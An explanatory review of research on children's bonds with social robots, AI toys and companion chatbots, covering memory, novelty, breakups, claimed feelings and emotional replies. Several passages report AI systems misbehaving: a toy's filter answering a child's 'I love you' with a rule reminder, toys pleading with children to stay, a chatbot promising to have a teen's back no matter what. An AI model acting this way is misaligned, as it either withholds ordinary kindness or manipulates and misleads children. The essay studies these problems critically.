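Ligthart, Neerincx and Hindriks (2022), in *Memory-Based Personalization for Fostering a Long-Term Child-Robot Relationship*, built a simpler version without a language model. Three professional writers scripted the lines for a small humanoid robot called Hero, leaving blanks for the children's answers. If a child's favourite animal was a sheep, the software picked out and stored the word "sheep", then used it later to complete a line beginning "I know you like". This is much less flexible than a language model, but it suits an experiment because researchers can switch off the memory without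 changing most of the conversation.

### Experiments on memory and personalisation

Forty-six Dutch schoolchildren, nearly all aged 8 to 10, started the study, which involved five conversations with Hero of about 15 minutes each over two months. For about half of them, Hero used the child's name, mentioned stored details, chose topics to match the child's interests and repeated a secret handshake they had made up together. The other children heard generic lines of the same length and got a wave instead of a handshake. The table covers the 44 who finished.

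| Measure | With memory | Without memory |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to Hero after the last session (average, out of 5) | 3.95 | 3.41 |
| Willingness to talk again after the last session (median, out of 5) | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Sense that each talk carried on from the one before (median, out of 5) | 4.75 | 3.50 |
| Children who smiled at the handshake or wave | 44% | 14% |
| Children who smiled at a line about something they had said, or at its generic substitute | 36% | 6% |

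The two groups felt about equally close to Hero after the first and third sessions. By the fifth, closeness had dropped by more than half a point in both groups, and by roughly half a point more in the group without memory. So the children with the personalised robot also grew less fond of it over the two months, though their affection faded less than the other group's.

It is hard to say how much of that is due to memory, because the personalised robot differed in so many ways at once. The other robot still didn't use the child's name at their fifth meeting, and some of the difference may come from that impoliteness. Children also didn't confide more in the robot that had stored their answers. Ligthart and colleagues suspect that their questions, such as why a child likes chilli on pizza, were too narrow to draw out anything more personal.

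In a larger experiment, Ligthart, De Droog and colleagues (*Back to School*, 2024) had children practise multiplication with a robot three times in one week. Nine months later the robot returned for a fourth session with 113 of them, by then aged 9 to 12. In the personalised version it greeted each child by name, did their handshake and listed five things the child had told it the year before.

On a four-point relationship scale, the median score fell from 3.8 to 3.6 without memory. With memory it stayed at 3.8, although scores overall still fell slightly. The difference between the groups after the fourth session was barely significant (p = 0.048), and the difference in their rates of decline was not significant. On its own, this is weak evidence that memory protects a bond, but it is more believable because the Hero study found a similar pattern.

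More surprisingly, many of the interviewed children felt remembered by a robot that had no record of them. Of the 26 interviewed children who had the version without memory, five wrongly believed that it had recalled their name, interests or handshake, and ten more felt remembered but couldn't explain why. Some felt remembered just because the robot said "nice to see you again". Seven of all 55 interviewed children did not feel remembered, and only two of them were disappointed. One child saw it as a chance to tell the robot something more current.

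About 60% of the personalised maths problems in the fourth session relied on details from nine months earlier, and the children found these problems no more interesting than the generic ones. Ligthart and colleagues suspect that some of the interests had changed or had never been strong. For example, a child who has to name a favourite wild animal will pick one but may forget it by the next day.

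Younger children may benefit less from a character's memory of earlier conversations. In *Persistent Memory in Repeated Child-Robot Conversations* by Leite, Pereira and Lehman (2017), 67 children aged 4 to 10 talked four times to a robot called PIPER within about an hour, with games in between. A hidden operator moved the robot and interpreted the children's speech. One version of PIPER started afresh each time, another referred back to earlier talks, and a third also offered opinions and ended by guessing the child's favourite activity.

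Among children aged 7 to 10, liking for PIPER rose by about half a point out of five with the third version and hardly at all with the forgetful one. Among those aged 4 to 6, it rose by half a point, but only with the forgetful version. Each subgroup had about eleven children, so these differences could easily be due to chance. But a robot that already has the answer asks fewer questions, and young children may like being asked. They may also miss a passing reference to an earlier conversation.

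The guess about the favourite activity seemed to please both age groups. In the last conversation, children reacted warmly in 36% of the moments that the researchers scored, compared with 16% when PIPER had a memory but asked the question instead. However, PIPER based the guess on ratings that the children had given to the experimenters elsewhere, rather than on memory of anything said in conversation.

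The evidence that personalisation can strengthen a bond, and not just slow its decline, comes from toddlers. In an experiment by Calvert, Richards and Kent, summarised by the Children's Digital Media Center, 18-month-olds spent three months with an unfamiliar interactive character, which the researchers had personalised to the child in one group but not in another. Toddlers with a personalised character nurtured it more as time went on. At 21 months, after watching a video of their character, they were also significantly better at putting things in order of size than toddlers who had seen no video, while those with the other character were not. The study included only 48 toddlers across three groups. Few 18-month-olds can tell a toy much about themselves, so the study tested a character that suits the child from the start rather than one that stores what the child says.

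The evidence on adolescents comes from personal accounts rather than experiments. *What Parents Can See* (2026), a study of posts in online forums for teenagers and parents, quotes a user who values a chatbot that "always remembers things and answers kindly". Namvarpour and colleagues point out, however, that if stored details make the conversations feel like a shared history, a forgotten detail or a change of model can feel like damage to the relationship rather than a technical fault.

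### When the novelty wears off

The children in Ligthart's study left their lessons one at a time to see the robot, so none of them had to choose between seeing it and playing football. Researchers can judge children's interest better when the children are free to leave.

Zhao and McEwen (2025), in *The robot that stayed*, summarise two well-known studies of children and robots. Kanda and colleagues put a humanoid robot in a primary school for nine weeks. The children were extremely excited at first, then played with it less and less of their own accord. In the other study, a robot called QRIO spent several hours a day in a toddler playroom for a few months, and after about two months some of the children ignored it. *A Longitudinal Study of Child Wellbeing Assessment via Online Interactions* (2024) mentions similar results from schools, where children became bored with robot tutors or responded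 less to them over repeated sessions.

In the QRIO experiment, toddlers' interaction with the robot got worse when the researchers limited the robot to predictable behaviour, and improved again when they restored its full repertoire. Boredom may therefore depend more on how predictable a robot is than on how long children have known it.

Children may also play less with a robot without caring less about it. By the eighth week, Kanda's schoolchildren treated the robot as an ordinary member of the class, and they worked together on an information board about its character. Ligthart and colleagues cite a two-month school trial, apparently the same one, in which children who thought they could be friends with the robot kept coming back, while those who saw it as a machine lost interest. Friendship may sustain interest, or children who are already bored may be quicker to call the robot a machine.

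Not every study finds a decline. The children who met Tega seven times over two months felt, if anything, slightly closer to it at the end. In *The Effects of Social Presence and Familiarity on Children–Robot Interactions*, Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2023) found that rapport rose over four days among 14 children at a robot programming workshop in Taiwan. But the children spent only about half an hour with the robot in total, which is too short for much novelty to wear off, and five others had dropped out or could not be included.

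Some of the reported decline may not be a decline in affection. Ligthart and colleagues suggest that children rate the friendship they hope to have for the first few sessions, and only later the one they have. Answers on the relationship scale were more consistent with one another after the fourth maths session than after the third, which would be expected if the children had become surer of what they were rating. This explanation is plausible, but it still points to a problem for designers, because it means the robot fell short of what the children had hoped for.

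Memory probably slows the decline a little in children of about 8 to 12 but doesn't stop it. Interest in what the robot talks about may matter more. In the fourth maths session, the relationship score correlated at 0.40 with children's interest in the problems and at 0.19 with feeling remembered. These correlations don't establish cause, but the comparison fits the QRIO result.

A language model could help with both, because it can produce new stories without a team of writers. None of these robots had one, so studies of them may underestimate how long a generative AI toy would hold a child's interest. But new sentences in the same cheerful voice might become predictable too. Finding out would require a study of several months in children's homes.

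### How children leave a character

Researchers call the end of a bond with a character a parasocial breakup, whether the child loses interest or the character disappears. Breakups with television characters are usually undramatic. Bond and Calvert asked parents of children aged 2 to 8 why these bonds had ended, and the most common answers were that the child had grown up, had been drawn to other characters or had got used to the old one.

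In *Children's Parasocial Breakups With Media Characters From the Perspective of the Parent* by Aguiar, Richards and colleagues (2019), 51% of the 138 parents surveyed said that their child had been through a breakup, after a bond of about two years. The two-year figure covers only bonds that had already ended, so it may leave out the longest ones. It is still much longer than the few weeks in which interest in the school robots faded. The comparison is slightly biased against the robots, because children choose their favourite characters and can watch them every day, whereas a researcher chose Hero and brought it in about once a week.

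Adolescents may take the end of a bond harder than adults. Cohen (2003), in *Parasocial breakups*, found that teenage television viewers expected to be more upset than adult viewers if they lost a favourite character. But he measured what they expected to feel, and people often misjudge how long a disappointment will last.

### The robot that families kept

A child can outgrow a character and still want to keep it. In 2021, 20 families in the Toronto area with children aged 3 to 6 took part in a study of Luka, a robot that recognises picture books and reads them aloud. Zhao and McEwen interviewed 19 of the families in 2025, when the children were 7 to 10 and no longer needed the robot for reading. Eighteen families still had it, and the other had passed it on to a younger cousin.

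The families estimated that they used Luka much less after the first year, and then only occasionally. Some turned it on for music or for a younger sibling's bedtime story. One eight-year-old had reversed the roles and now taught it stories. Another child kept it on a shelf beside old favourites and liked knowing they were there.

Eight of the children called the robot a friend or part of the family. Ten suggested that it might have feelings or get lonely, usually with a sheepish laugh. But when the battery ran flat, one nine-year-old cried that they had killed the robot. He calmed down once it restarted, and his mother has kept it charged since.

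Zhao and McEwen conclude that emotional attachment helps explain why families kept the robots. The interviews support this for some families, but keeping something is weak evidence of a bond. The families had bought the robots, and people are reluctant to throw away an expensive object that works. Keeping the robot may also reflect the parents' attachment more than the child's. One father admitted that he was the one who had refused to give it away, and one parent said that throwing it out would feel wrong, like throwing out a gift. Several parents treated Luka as a memento of the years when their child learned to read, much as they might keep a first pair of shoes.

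The families had this choice because Luka's basic functions did not depend on the company's servers and kept working after the software updates stopped.

### When a company takes the character away

Moxie was a $799 robot with an animated face. Gizmodo's *Moxie's $799 Robot Companion for Children Is Going to Die* reports that its makers marketed it to children aged 5 to 10 as a trusted companion for talking about their interests and emotions. A large language model running on remote servers generated its conversation. In December 2024 its maker, Embodied, announced that it was closing. Embodied expected all the robots to stop working, probably within days, according to Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024). Jacobs (2024), in *Sorry, kid, your robot friend is about to die*, reports that the company promised parents a guide to telling their children.

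The closure and the short notice are well documented, but there is much less evidence about how children reacted. AppleInsider's *The death of a robot designed for autistic children* includes a post about a father who had to break the news to his daughter, and compares the loss, for a child, to a death in the family. DeGeurin (2024), in *‘I love you… goodbye’*, predicted that children across the United States would spend days or weeks saying goodbye. That prediction isn't evidence of what children did, and parents are much more likely to post about a child who sobs than one who barely reacts. Some children were surely heartbroken, but these reports don't show whether it was one in three or one in fifty, or how those children were doing a month later.

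Research on television has a similar gap. *When TV neighbours become good friends* notes that most work on the deaths of fictional characters has relied on existing material such as social media posts, and that few researchers have studied grief over these endings directly. The paper itself studies fans of the soap opera *Neighbours* rather than children.

On 25 November 2025, Character.AI, a much larger service with more than 10 million user-made characters, withdrew open-ended chat from under-18s as a safety measure. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) notes that signing up with a false age is easy and that, anecdotally, young people still get in. The bond may therefore not have ended for some of them.

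Earlier posts suggest how teenagers might have reacted. In *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues (2026) analysed 318 posts about Character.AI by users who gave their age as 13 to 17. Some had stopped or cut down because they recognised that the chats were harming them, others because life offline had picked up, and others because they were frustrated with restrictions on the platform. So teenagers can respond to a restriction by leaving in annoyance as well as by grieving. But the posts end in April 2025, seven months before the withdrawal. The researchers also searched for words like "addict" and "obsess", so teenagers who used the chatbot casually would rarely appear.

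The larger collection of 3,930 posts by probable teenagers includes accounts of grief, and Namvarpour and colleagues found that knowing the companion was artificial did not prevent it. This collection also leans towards distress, because the instructions for selecting quotations gave priority to attachment, difficulty stopping and loneliness. It can show that such grief occurs, but not how often. (Whether distress on losing a chatbot is a sign of dependence is a separate question.)

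### Outgrowing a character and losing one

A child usually outgrows Dora gradually and by her own choice. By the time she stops asking for the episodes, she probably has another favourite. The old episodes still exist, so she can go back to them, as she may want to on a day when she is ill. The families with Luka had much the same freedom, and many of the children went back to Luka now and then.

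When a company removes a character, the timing doesn't depend on whether the child is ready. A five-year-old who had owned a Moxie robot for a month and a ten-year-old who had lost interest in theirs got the same few days' notice. The ten-year-old may hardly have noticed, but the five-year-old still has the robot in her bedroom after it stops talking, and her parents have to explain why. Bankruptcy is hard to understand at five, and "it died" is easier but may frighten her more.

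The loss is also more complete than when a television series ends. A child can still watch recordings of a cancelled programme, but no recording of a responsive character could answer her. If the company also deletes its database, the note about the tooth is lost. The online version of DeGeurin's article includes a pointer to a possible open-source restoration of Moxie. Such a restoration might make conversation possible again, but without the stored notes the child would have to reintroduce herself.

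Character.AI's withdrawal falls somewhere between the two. Adults can still talk to the characters, so a sixteen-year-old has lost access to something that still exists. He can also open another chatbot the same evening and describe the old character to it. That might soften the loss, or it might just move the bond to a different company without its history. Researchers could learn a good deal by following teenagers through the next such closure, if possible from before the announcement, and including those who don't post about it.

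## Characters that say they have feelings

A child who loses a character may worry that it misses her, especially if it talked about its feelings. Some designers write such talk because they expect it to bring a child closer to the character. Lym, Son and colleagues (2024), in *Child-centered home service design for a family robot companion*, describe PIBO, a robot that 50 South Korean children aged five to seven tried at home. Before it arrives, the family watches a video of about two and a half minutes. According to the video, PIBO has no friends on Earth, the child will be its first, and it hopes to become a dear friend who shares secrets. After four days, 92% of the children were satisfied with the service. They all had the same introduction, so the trial cannot show whether the talk of having no friends affected their satisfaction.

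### From "I care" to feeling close

Suppose a twelve-year-old tells a chatbot that her classmates ignored her ideas, and it replies, "I care, and I'm always here to listen to you." To make ordinary sense of the reply, she has to anthropomorphize the chatbot, picturing a speaker who can care. Maeda and Quan-Haase argue that personal pronouns and affirmations encourage users to fill in a context that the software lacks, so users partly create the caring friend themselves.

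A television presenter can tell all his viewers that he cares about them, but a chatbot can say it in reply to a child who has just described her bad day. Because the reply is about her day, she may feel that what happened to her has affected somebody. She can have that sense of reciprocity without ever having considered whether chatbots have feelings.

The girl may then tell the chatbot more. According to Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor's social penetration theory (1973), people grow close by taking turns revealing things about themselves, starting with harmless facts and moving on to fears and values. Someone who hears a confidence often feels inclined to return it. *On sharing and caring* (van Straten, Peter and colleagues, 2022) summarises research in which adults felt more drawn to a computer that disclosed something about itself, and disclosed more in return. If the chatbot says that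 it gets lonely too, the girl may answer with a secret, and sharing it may make the chatbot seem like a friend to her.

In children, there is much more evidence for the beginning and end of this sequence than for the middle. The 2019 review by van Straten and colleagues covers 86 studies of children and robots. Children tended to feel closer to robots that responded to them, interacted emotionally, or acted younger and less capable than the child. They also tended to feel closer to robots that disclosed things about themselves, though less consistently. Some expressiveness seemed necessary, but adding more did not help.

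Only one of the 86 studies directly tested whether a child's state of mind during the conversation was associated with wanting a friendship, and it measured the child's engagement, not anthropomorphism. Half of the studies included 27 children or fewer. In a later experiment, *Exploring Children's Preferences for Taking Care of a Social Robot* (2022), children felt closer to a robot in a "connection" condition than in a "utility" condition (4.0 versus 2.6), but did not rate it as significantly more humanlike. The experiment included only ten children, so it could easily have missed a difference in humanlikeness.

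### A robot that confides

*On sharing and caring* tested self-disclosure on its own, with 293 children aged 7 to 10 at a science museum in Amsterdam. Each child spent three or four minutes asking eight set questions of Nao, a small humanoid robot controlled by the experimenter. Nao told some children only facts, for instance that newer robots would come along one day. It confided to others that the researchers would replace it if it began to malfunction, and that it went into a closet when everybody left. With these children it also used phrases such as "I usually don't talk about this".

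The confidences made no difference to trust or closeness, which averaged 3.50 out of 5 with them and 3.54 without. Children who heard the confidences were slightly less likely to think that Nao understood their feelings (3.25 against 3.45), though this result barely reached statistical significance. When Nao asked the children about their age or favourite sport, trust rose from 3.85 to 4.09, but closeness did not change significantly.

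van Straten and colleagues suggest that the robot revealed too much too soon. Some children also doubted that they were hearing anything special, since so many others were taking part. And none of them confided anything in return, perhaps because their relatives could stay in the room. The experiment therefore tested only the first half of an exchange of confidences. The researchers suspect that closeness depends more on what the child shares than on what the robot does. If so, a toy that never mentions feelings but listens well could produce as strong a bond as a toy that says it is lonely.

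Adolescents may react differently. In an experiment that the same paper describes, high-school students felt closer to a robot that said it felt worry, embarrassment and loneliness than to one that gave only facts, and trusted it more. Confiding matters more in friendships as children get older, which could explain the difference. But the pacing could also explain it, because that robot introduced its feelings gradually, while Nao began almost at once.

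### Telling children that a robot feels nothing

If children feel close to a robot because they think it has feelings, they should feel less close once they learn that it has none. Early tests found little evidence of this. In *Effects of Framing a Robot as a Social Agent*, researchers introduced a robot to young children as either a social being or a machine before a ten-minute game. The two groups differed only subtly in where they looked, although more parents in the "social" group thought their child had been talkative and less shy.

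van Straten, Peter and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency about a Robot's Lack of Human Psychological Capacities*, thought that such introductions missed the point. A child can know that a robot is a machine and still think that it has feelings, so they addressed the feelings directly. At six Dutch primary schools, 144 children aged 8 and 9 each spent about 12 minutes with Nao, which played a guessing game, told a story and danced. An experimenter interrupted 14 times. With half the children, she added trivia about things like fairy tales or football. With the others, she explained what Nao lacked. When it asked about a favourite colour, she pointed out that machines don't like or dislike anything. Later she explained that Nao was plastic and wires and couldn't be happy or sad. The robot's own lines were the same for everyone, and her two scripts differed in length by only two words.

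| Children's average rating (out of 5) | Told what Nao lacks | Told trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Nao thinks, chooses and can be happy or angry | 1.60 | 3.53 |
| Nao is alive | 1.79 | 2.95 |
| Nao is like me | 1.89 | 2.74 |
| Talking to Nao felt like being with a person | 3.46 | 3.78 |
| Trust in Nao | 3.89 | 4.33 |
| Closeness to Nao | 3.75 | 3.89 |

The explanations nearly eliminated the children's belief that Nao could think and feel, lowering it by almost two points. Closeness fell by 0.14, which was not statistically significant. The plausible range, based on the published figures, runs from a rise of 0.1 to a fall of almost 0.4, so a modest loss of closeness is possible, but even the largest plausible fall would be much smaller than the fall in belief.

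Trust fell more clearly, but perhaps for another reason. The experimenter also showed the children some of Nao's failures. She turned it to face the wrong way, and it carried on talking. She had the child give it an unexpected answer, and it couldn't respond properly. Anyone might trust a robot less after that, whether or not it had feelings. (Even the honest version left out the assistant who was secretly controlling Nao.)

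Two later experiments by the same group had different results. In *The wizard and I*, van Straten, Peter and Kühne told some of 168 children aged 7 to 10 about the hidden operator. Those children thought Nao was less autonomous and less humanlike, but felt just as close to it and trusted it just as much. In *Transparent robots* (2023), with 276 children aged 8 to 10, the robot itself explained that it was a machine without human capacities. Closeness and trust both fell, seemingly in part because children saw the robot as less humanlike.

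The larger sample may have detected a small effect that the 2020 study missed. Hearing this from the robot may also hurt more than hearing it from an adult. In 2020 the researchers avoided letting the robot explain, because a robot that describes its own limits seems self-aware. An experiment in which the robot and an adult gave the same explanation could separate these possibilities.

For children of about 8 to 10, a plain explanation greatly reduces belief in a robot's mind and may reduce trust, but it only slightly reduces affection. In all three experiments, children met the robot once and it spoke prepared lines. Parts of the 2020 script would be wrong for a generative AI toy. The experimenter told children that Nao could say only what someone had put into its computer, and that it couldn't react to whatever came into their heads. A toy with a language model can react to whatever a child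 says, so an honest adult would have the much harder task of explaining why a fitting reply is still no sign of affection.

Telling younger children that a robot can't think or feel may also make them learn less from it. The Psychologist reports research by Kimberly Brink and Henry Wellman in which preschoolers apparently needed to believe that even a reliably accurate robot had some humanlike attributes before they would learn well from it. The Dutch script denied both thought and feeling. Telling a three-year-old only that a robot has no feelings might not undermine her trust in what it knows.

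### Two chatbots and a bad day at school

*I am here for you*, the main experiment on adolescents, compares the relational and transparent styles. In this preregistered study, Pilyoung Kim, Yun Xie and Sujin Yang had 284 pairs of American parents and 11- to 15-year-olds read one conversation in each style. Both conversations were about a student whose group had ignored their ideas.

The chatbot with the relational style said it hated what had happened and was proud of the student, and promised, "I've got your back no matter what happens." The one with the transparent style said that AI doesn't experience feelings, then described feelings that many students have and what research shows. Both encouraged the student to speak to the group. The researchers used GPT-4.5 to generate the conversations, which were 175 and 179 words long.

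Of the adolescents, 66.8% preferred the relational style, 13.8% preferred the transparent style and the rest liked both equally. Of the parents, who chose on their child's behalf, 53.4% picked the relational style and 28.8% the transparent one. These percentages leave out 31 adolescents and 19 parents who wanted neither chatbot or weren't sure. With them included, about 60% of the adolescents and half of the parents chose the relational style. Twenty-seven adolescents wanted neither chatbot, compared with about 35 who preferred the transparent one.

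Differences in the answer options may have exaggerated the gap between adolescents and parents. Adolescents chose between "Chatbot A" and "Chatbot B", while parents chose between the friendly "best-friend" chatbot and the honest "helper" chatbot. Some parents may have been reluctant to reject a chatbot described as honest.

The adolescents also rated each chatbot from 1 to 5. The p-values come from the published tests, which adjusted for characteristics such as age.

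| Adolescents' rating | Relational | Transparent | Gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional closeness | 3.62 | 2.83 | 0.79 | below 0.001 |
| Human-likeness | 4.03 | 3.30 | 0.73 | 0.025 |
| Likability | 4.38 | 3.77 | 0.61 | below 0.001 |
| Helpfulness | 4.29 | 3.88 | 0.41 | 0.082 |
| Trust | 3.95 | 3.64 | 0.31 | 0.015 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that adolescents found the two styles similarly helpful, so a chatbot could be open about what it is without becoming less useful. That would be good news, but their figures give it little support. The gap in helpfulness is larger than the gap in trust, although only trust reached significance. A rough check uses the standard deviations of the two helpfulness ratings, 1.04 and 1.14. If adolescents' two ratings were unrelated, the standard error of the gap would be

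√(1.04² + 1.14²) / √284 ≈ 0.09

and if those who gave one chatbot a high rating tended to do the same for the other, it would be smaller still. A gap of 0.41 is at least four times that error, so a simple comparison would find a clear difference.

The adjustments may explain why the published test found no clear difference in helpfulness. In this kind of model, the test can estimate the gap for an imaginary adolescent aged zero unless researchers first subtract the average age from each adolescent's age. In the supplementary analyses, helpfulness and trust both differed clearly between the styles when the researchers adjusted for use of companion apps, but neither did when they adjusted for how often adolescents used ChatGPT. It is therefore hard to accept the difference in trust while treating the two styles as equally helpful. Adolescents probably found the transparent chatbot somewhat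 less helpful, though 3.88 out of 5 is still a good rating.

### Who preferred the warmer chatbot

Adolescents who preferred the relational style had poorer family relationships, according to their parents. They averaged 46.6, against 51.9 for those who preferred the transparent style, on a scale where the reference population averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10. The adolescents who preferred the relational style also reported more stress and more anxiety (51.3 against 44.9 on a similar scale). Parents' ratings of depression did not differ significantly between the groups. Kim and colleagues suggest that adolescents who lack support elsewhere may look for it in a chatbot that sounds caring.

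That may be true, but the adolescents who preferred the relational style were most of the sample, and their anxiety was close to the population average. The 35 or so who chose the transparent chatbot were unusual in being calmer than most. The finding might be as much about relaxed adolescents from close families not needing the relational style as about troubled ones needing it. Preference also accounted for only about 5% of the variation in family relationships and in anxiety, so it would be a poor way to identify an adolescent at risk.

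### What the two conversations changed

The participants read conversations between a student and a chatbot instead of chatting themselves. The student thanks the chatbot in the relational version, but in the transparent version never thanks it and worries about seeming annoying. Participants may have preferred the relational chatbot partly because it seemed to be cheering the student up.

The two chatbots also differed in several ways. The transparent one mentioned only once that AI has no feelings, but it avoided the word "I" and sounded formal throughout the conversation. The adolescents may have disliked the honesty, the impersonal voice or the lack of warmth. The most useful addition would be a chatbot that was both warm and honest. It might tell the student that being ignored sounds horrible, and add that it is a computer program and that a friend or parent might like to hear about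 this too.

The Dutch experiments suggest that a friendly chatbot could say it has no feelings with little loss of closeness. In the 2020 study, Nao stayed just as friendly while an adult told children that it felt nothing, and closeness fell by only 0.14. In the study of American adolescents, the chatbot's whole manner changed, and closeness fell by 0.79. The ages, characters and questions differed too much for a direct comparison, but the contrast is what one would expect if tone mattered more than the disclaimer.

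The American study does not show that the adolescents believed the chatbot cared, either. Its questions about human-likeness covered whether the chatbot seemed realistic, lifelike or aware, for example, but none covered feelings, and an adolescent can find a line of dialogue lifelike without thinking that anyone means it.

### Deception or puppetry

The objection to characters that say they have feelings is that they deceive children. A character that says "I care about you" appears to be reporting a feeling. The company that wrote or allowed the sentence has no good reason to think it is true, but a child may believe it and therefore confide more in the character or feel responsible for it. Van Straten and colleagues cite a set of ethical principles for robotics, which holds that robots should not deceive vulnerable users in order to exploit them, and that it should be clear that robots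 are machines.

*Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025) applies the philosopher John Danaher's distinction between two kinds of robot deception to children's interactions with robots. In superficial state deception, a robot seems to have a capacity it lacks, such as affection. In hidden state deception, it conceals a capacity it has, such as recording. The paper considers hidden state deception more likely to cause harm, but argues that superficial state deception may be worse for children than for adults, because long contact can persuade a child that she is forming a relationship the robot is incapable of.

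The reply is that these statements are fiction. A puppeteer whose puppet says it is sad isn't lying, because a line in a play isn't a factual claim. Some researchers compare social robots to stage magic, in which the audience enjoys an illusion. Maeda and Quan-Haase similarly argue that people may treat chatbots "as if" they were human out of playfulness, without believing that they are. The Dutch results fit this view fairly well. Children who had repeatedly heard that Nao felt nothing still liked it, much as a child can love a puppet after seeing the hand inside.

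An audience has to know that it is watching a performance. Maeda and Quan-Haase recall Lonelygirl15, a YouTube series from the mid-2000s that looked like a girl's video diary. Viewers took it for real life, and when they learned that an actress was playing the girl, many felt betrayed and some attacked the actress. A puppet show has a stage and an ending, and the puppet is usually sad about something in the story. A companion chatbot has neither a stage nor an ending to show that it is performing, and the girl who tells it about her classmates is describing real events.

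A spoken disclaimer may not be enough either, because a robot can also express feelings through movement. In *Emotionally Expressive Robots* (2025), an exploratory study, children made a necklace with an expressive robot and tended to follow its suggestions. Non-verbal cues seemed to be enough to make them respond with empathy. This response gives designers some influence over what a child does, and a few toys use it by pleading with the child to stay.

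The comparison with puppets is more convincing for affection than for promises. A child loses little by pretending that PIBO is lonely. But a chatbot's promise to have an adolescent's back "no matter what happens" is unsafe whether or not the chatbot has feelings. She could lose a lot by relying on it, because the chatbot can't speak to her teacher and its maker may withdraw it.

Secrets raise the same problem. In *Designing Social Robots for Inclusive Child Wellbeing Assessment* (2026), people from communities that support children with language disorders or experience of forced migration worried that children quickly come to see a robot as very human. They wanted adults to explain the robot's role first, including that it records what the child says and that the conversation will not stay private. PIBO's introduction invites the child to share secrets, but Lym and colleagues also designed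 the robot as a "family messenger" that passes children's feelings on to their parents.

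## How characters handle a child's feelings

Children also tell characters about their own feelings. In a University of Cambridge study, a three-year-old told Gabbo, a soft toy made by Curio, that he was sad. It replied, "Don't worry! I'm a happy little bot," and asked what they should talk about next. According to Dezeen's *AI toys could stunt emotional development of young children, study warns* (2026), the toy had misheard "I'm sad" as "you're sad".

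To reply well, a character must hear the child's words correctly, recognise the feeling behind them and respond to that feeling. If the problem is more than a toy can handle, the character should also steer the child towards an adult. Recent studies of children with AI toys have recorded failures at each of these steps.

### Where a reply goes wrong

Young children's speech is hard to follow because they stop halfway through a sentence, interrupt and change the subject. Restin (2026) reports in *Cambridge study suggests GenAI toys offer toddlers too little emotional support* that the AI toy Gabbo didn't listen while it was talking and sometimes cut in when a child paused for a second. It also mistook parents' voices for the child's. An adult who misheard a child would probably still notice the child's expression or tone of voice, which a language model working from a transcript cannot do.

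Even an accurate transcript may not reveal what a child means. Children in the University of Washington study teased a toy by asking whether it had chocolate on its face. It replied, "my favorite candy is you," and when they laughed, it said it was glad to have made them smile. Dangol and colleagues found that the toys repeatedly missed this kind of teasing. A transcript could also mislead a toy when a child says "I'm fine" in a small voice.

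In the Cambridge study's best-known exchange, a five-year-old told Gabbo, "I love you," and it answered, "As a friendly reminder, please ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines provided." The software had apparently recognized her words well enough, but its reply went wrong. Restin attributes the reply to a filter meant to keep the language model suitable for children.

Jenny Gibson, one of the two Cambridge researchers, suggested to Dezeen that this was "overcompensation" by the toy's safeguards. She doesn't think a toy should say it loves the child back. She would have it call the remark sweet, explain that it is a toy without feelings like the child's, and offer a hug. That seems a much better answer, and the Dutch experiments with Nao suggest that such honesty does little to reduce children's affection at eight or nine. Gibson would want families to try it first, which is sensible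 because a three-year-old may understand the hug but not the explanation.

Shah and Murphy-Reuter point out that when the AI toy Gremmy told a five-year-old to find a charger, it didn't suggest asking a parent. A toy that doesn't mention adults when its battery is flat may not mention them when a child is frightened either, even though suggesting that the child get an adult seems like the easiest step.

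A toy could instead alert the parents, but children may object. Dangol and colleagues gave children unfinished comic strips, including one in which a toy mentions a child's secret in front of the family. One boy drew himself getting angry and throwing the toy in the bin. A girl wanted an apology, put the toy alone in the playroom and decided to tell it no more secrets. So a toy that reports a worry may get the child help once, but the child may never confide in it again. Telling the child at the start what the toy will pass on would at least be fairer.

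### Fourteen children and Gabbo

The Cambridge researchers, Gibson and Emily Goodacre, worked mainly in areas with high levels of disadvantage. They filmed 14 children playing with Gabbo at London children's centres, according to the University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children*. They then interviewed each child and a parent, using a drawing activity to help the conversation. The children were three to five years old and played for 6 to 15 minutes, according to the recruitment site AcademicJobs.

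Most of the children liked Gabbo. They hugged and kissed it, and one suggested a game of hide-and-seek. *A super-duper awesome pet*, the researchers' paper on these sessions, also describes children wondering what the toy could perceive and wanting to include other people in the game. Gabbo worked poorly with groups, partly because it mixed up the speakers. Some children said afterwards that they hadn't enjoyed playing with it because it misunderstood them.

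Gabbo also struggled with pretend play, which an ordinary teddy bear doesn't interrupt because it can't respond. When a three-year-old tried to put Gabbo to bed, it told her that it never got tired and was ready for more fun. When a child offered it an imaginary present, it said, "I can't open the present," and changed the subject.

These failures matter for feelings as well as fun. Dangol and colleagues cite research suggesting that imaginative and social play helps children develop empathy, express emotions and learn to control them. A girl who puts a toy to bed may be practising looking after somebody, or working out why she has to go to bed herself. If the toy says it doesn't sleep, she has to argue with it or find another game.

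Language models can generate endless stories, so it is odd for one to be bad at make-believe. Gabbo's replies were literally true, possibly because instructions to be honest about being a machine also affected how it responded to imaginary presents. This is only a guess, but other exchanges show that a toy can be honest without spoiling a game. In the Washington study, a girl asked Grem, another Curio toy, whether it liked swimming in the dump. It answered that it couldn't swim, but that if it could, it would love to swim at a beautiful beach. Gabbo also managed a spaceship race with one of the Cambridge children. It started the countdown with "three", she continued with "two, one", and it finished with "Blast off!"

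The filmed sessions show clearly what can go wrong, but not how often it happens at home. Because there was no comparison toy, they also can't show whether the sad boy was worse off than he would have been with a silent bear. Goodacre worries that children will tell a toy about their feelings instead of telling a grown-up, and get comfort from neither. The fear is reasonable, but the children in this study had adults close by. To test it, researchers would need to find out who children go to at home before and after they get a toy like this.

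The researchers also surveyed people who work with young children, then held focus groups and workshops with some of them and with 19 leaders of children's charities. About half of those surveyed didn't know where to find reliable information on AI safety for young children, and 69% thought their sector needed more guidance. AcademicJobs reports 39 replies, so these figures represent roughly 19 and 27 people.

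*Is it a friend, or is it a robot?* reports consultations in which participants thought that AI toys might help with language but shouldn't take on social roles such as friendship. That distinction may be hard to maintain with a three-year-old, because children practise talking by telling somebody what is on their minds. A child whose toy helps her find the word "sad" will sometimes tell the toy that she is sad.

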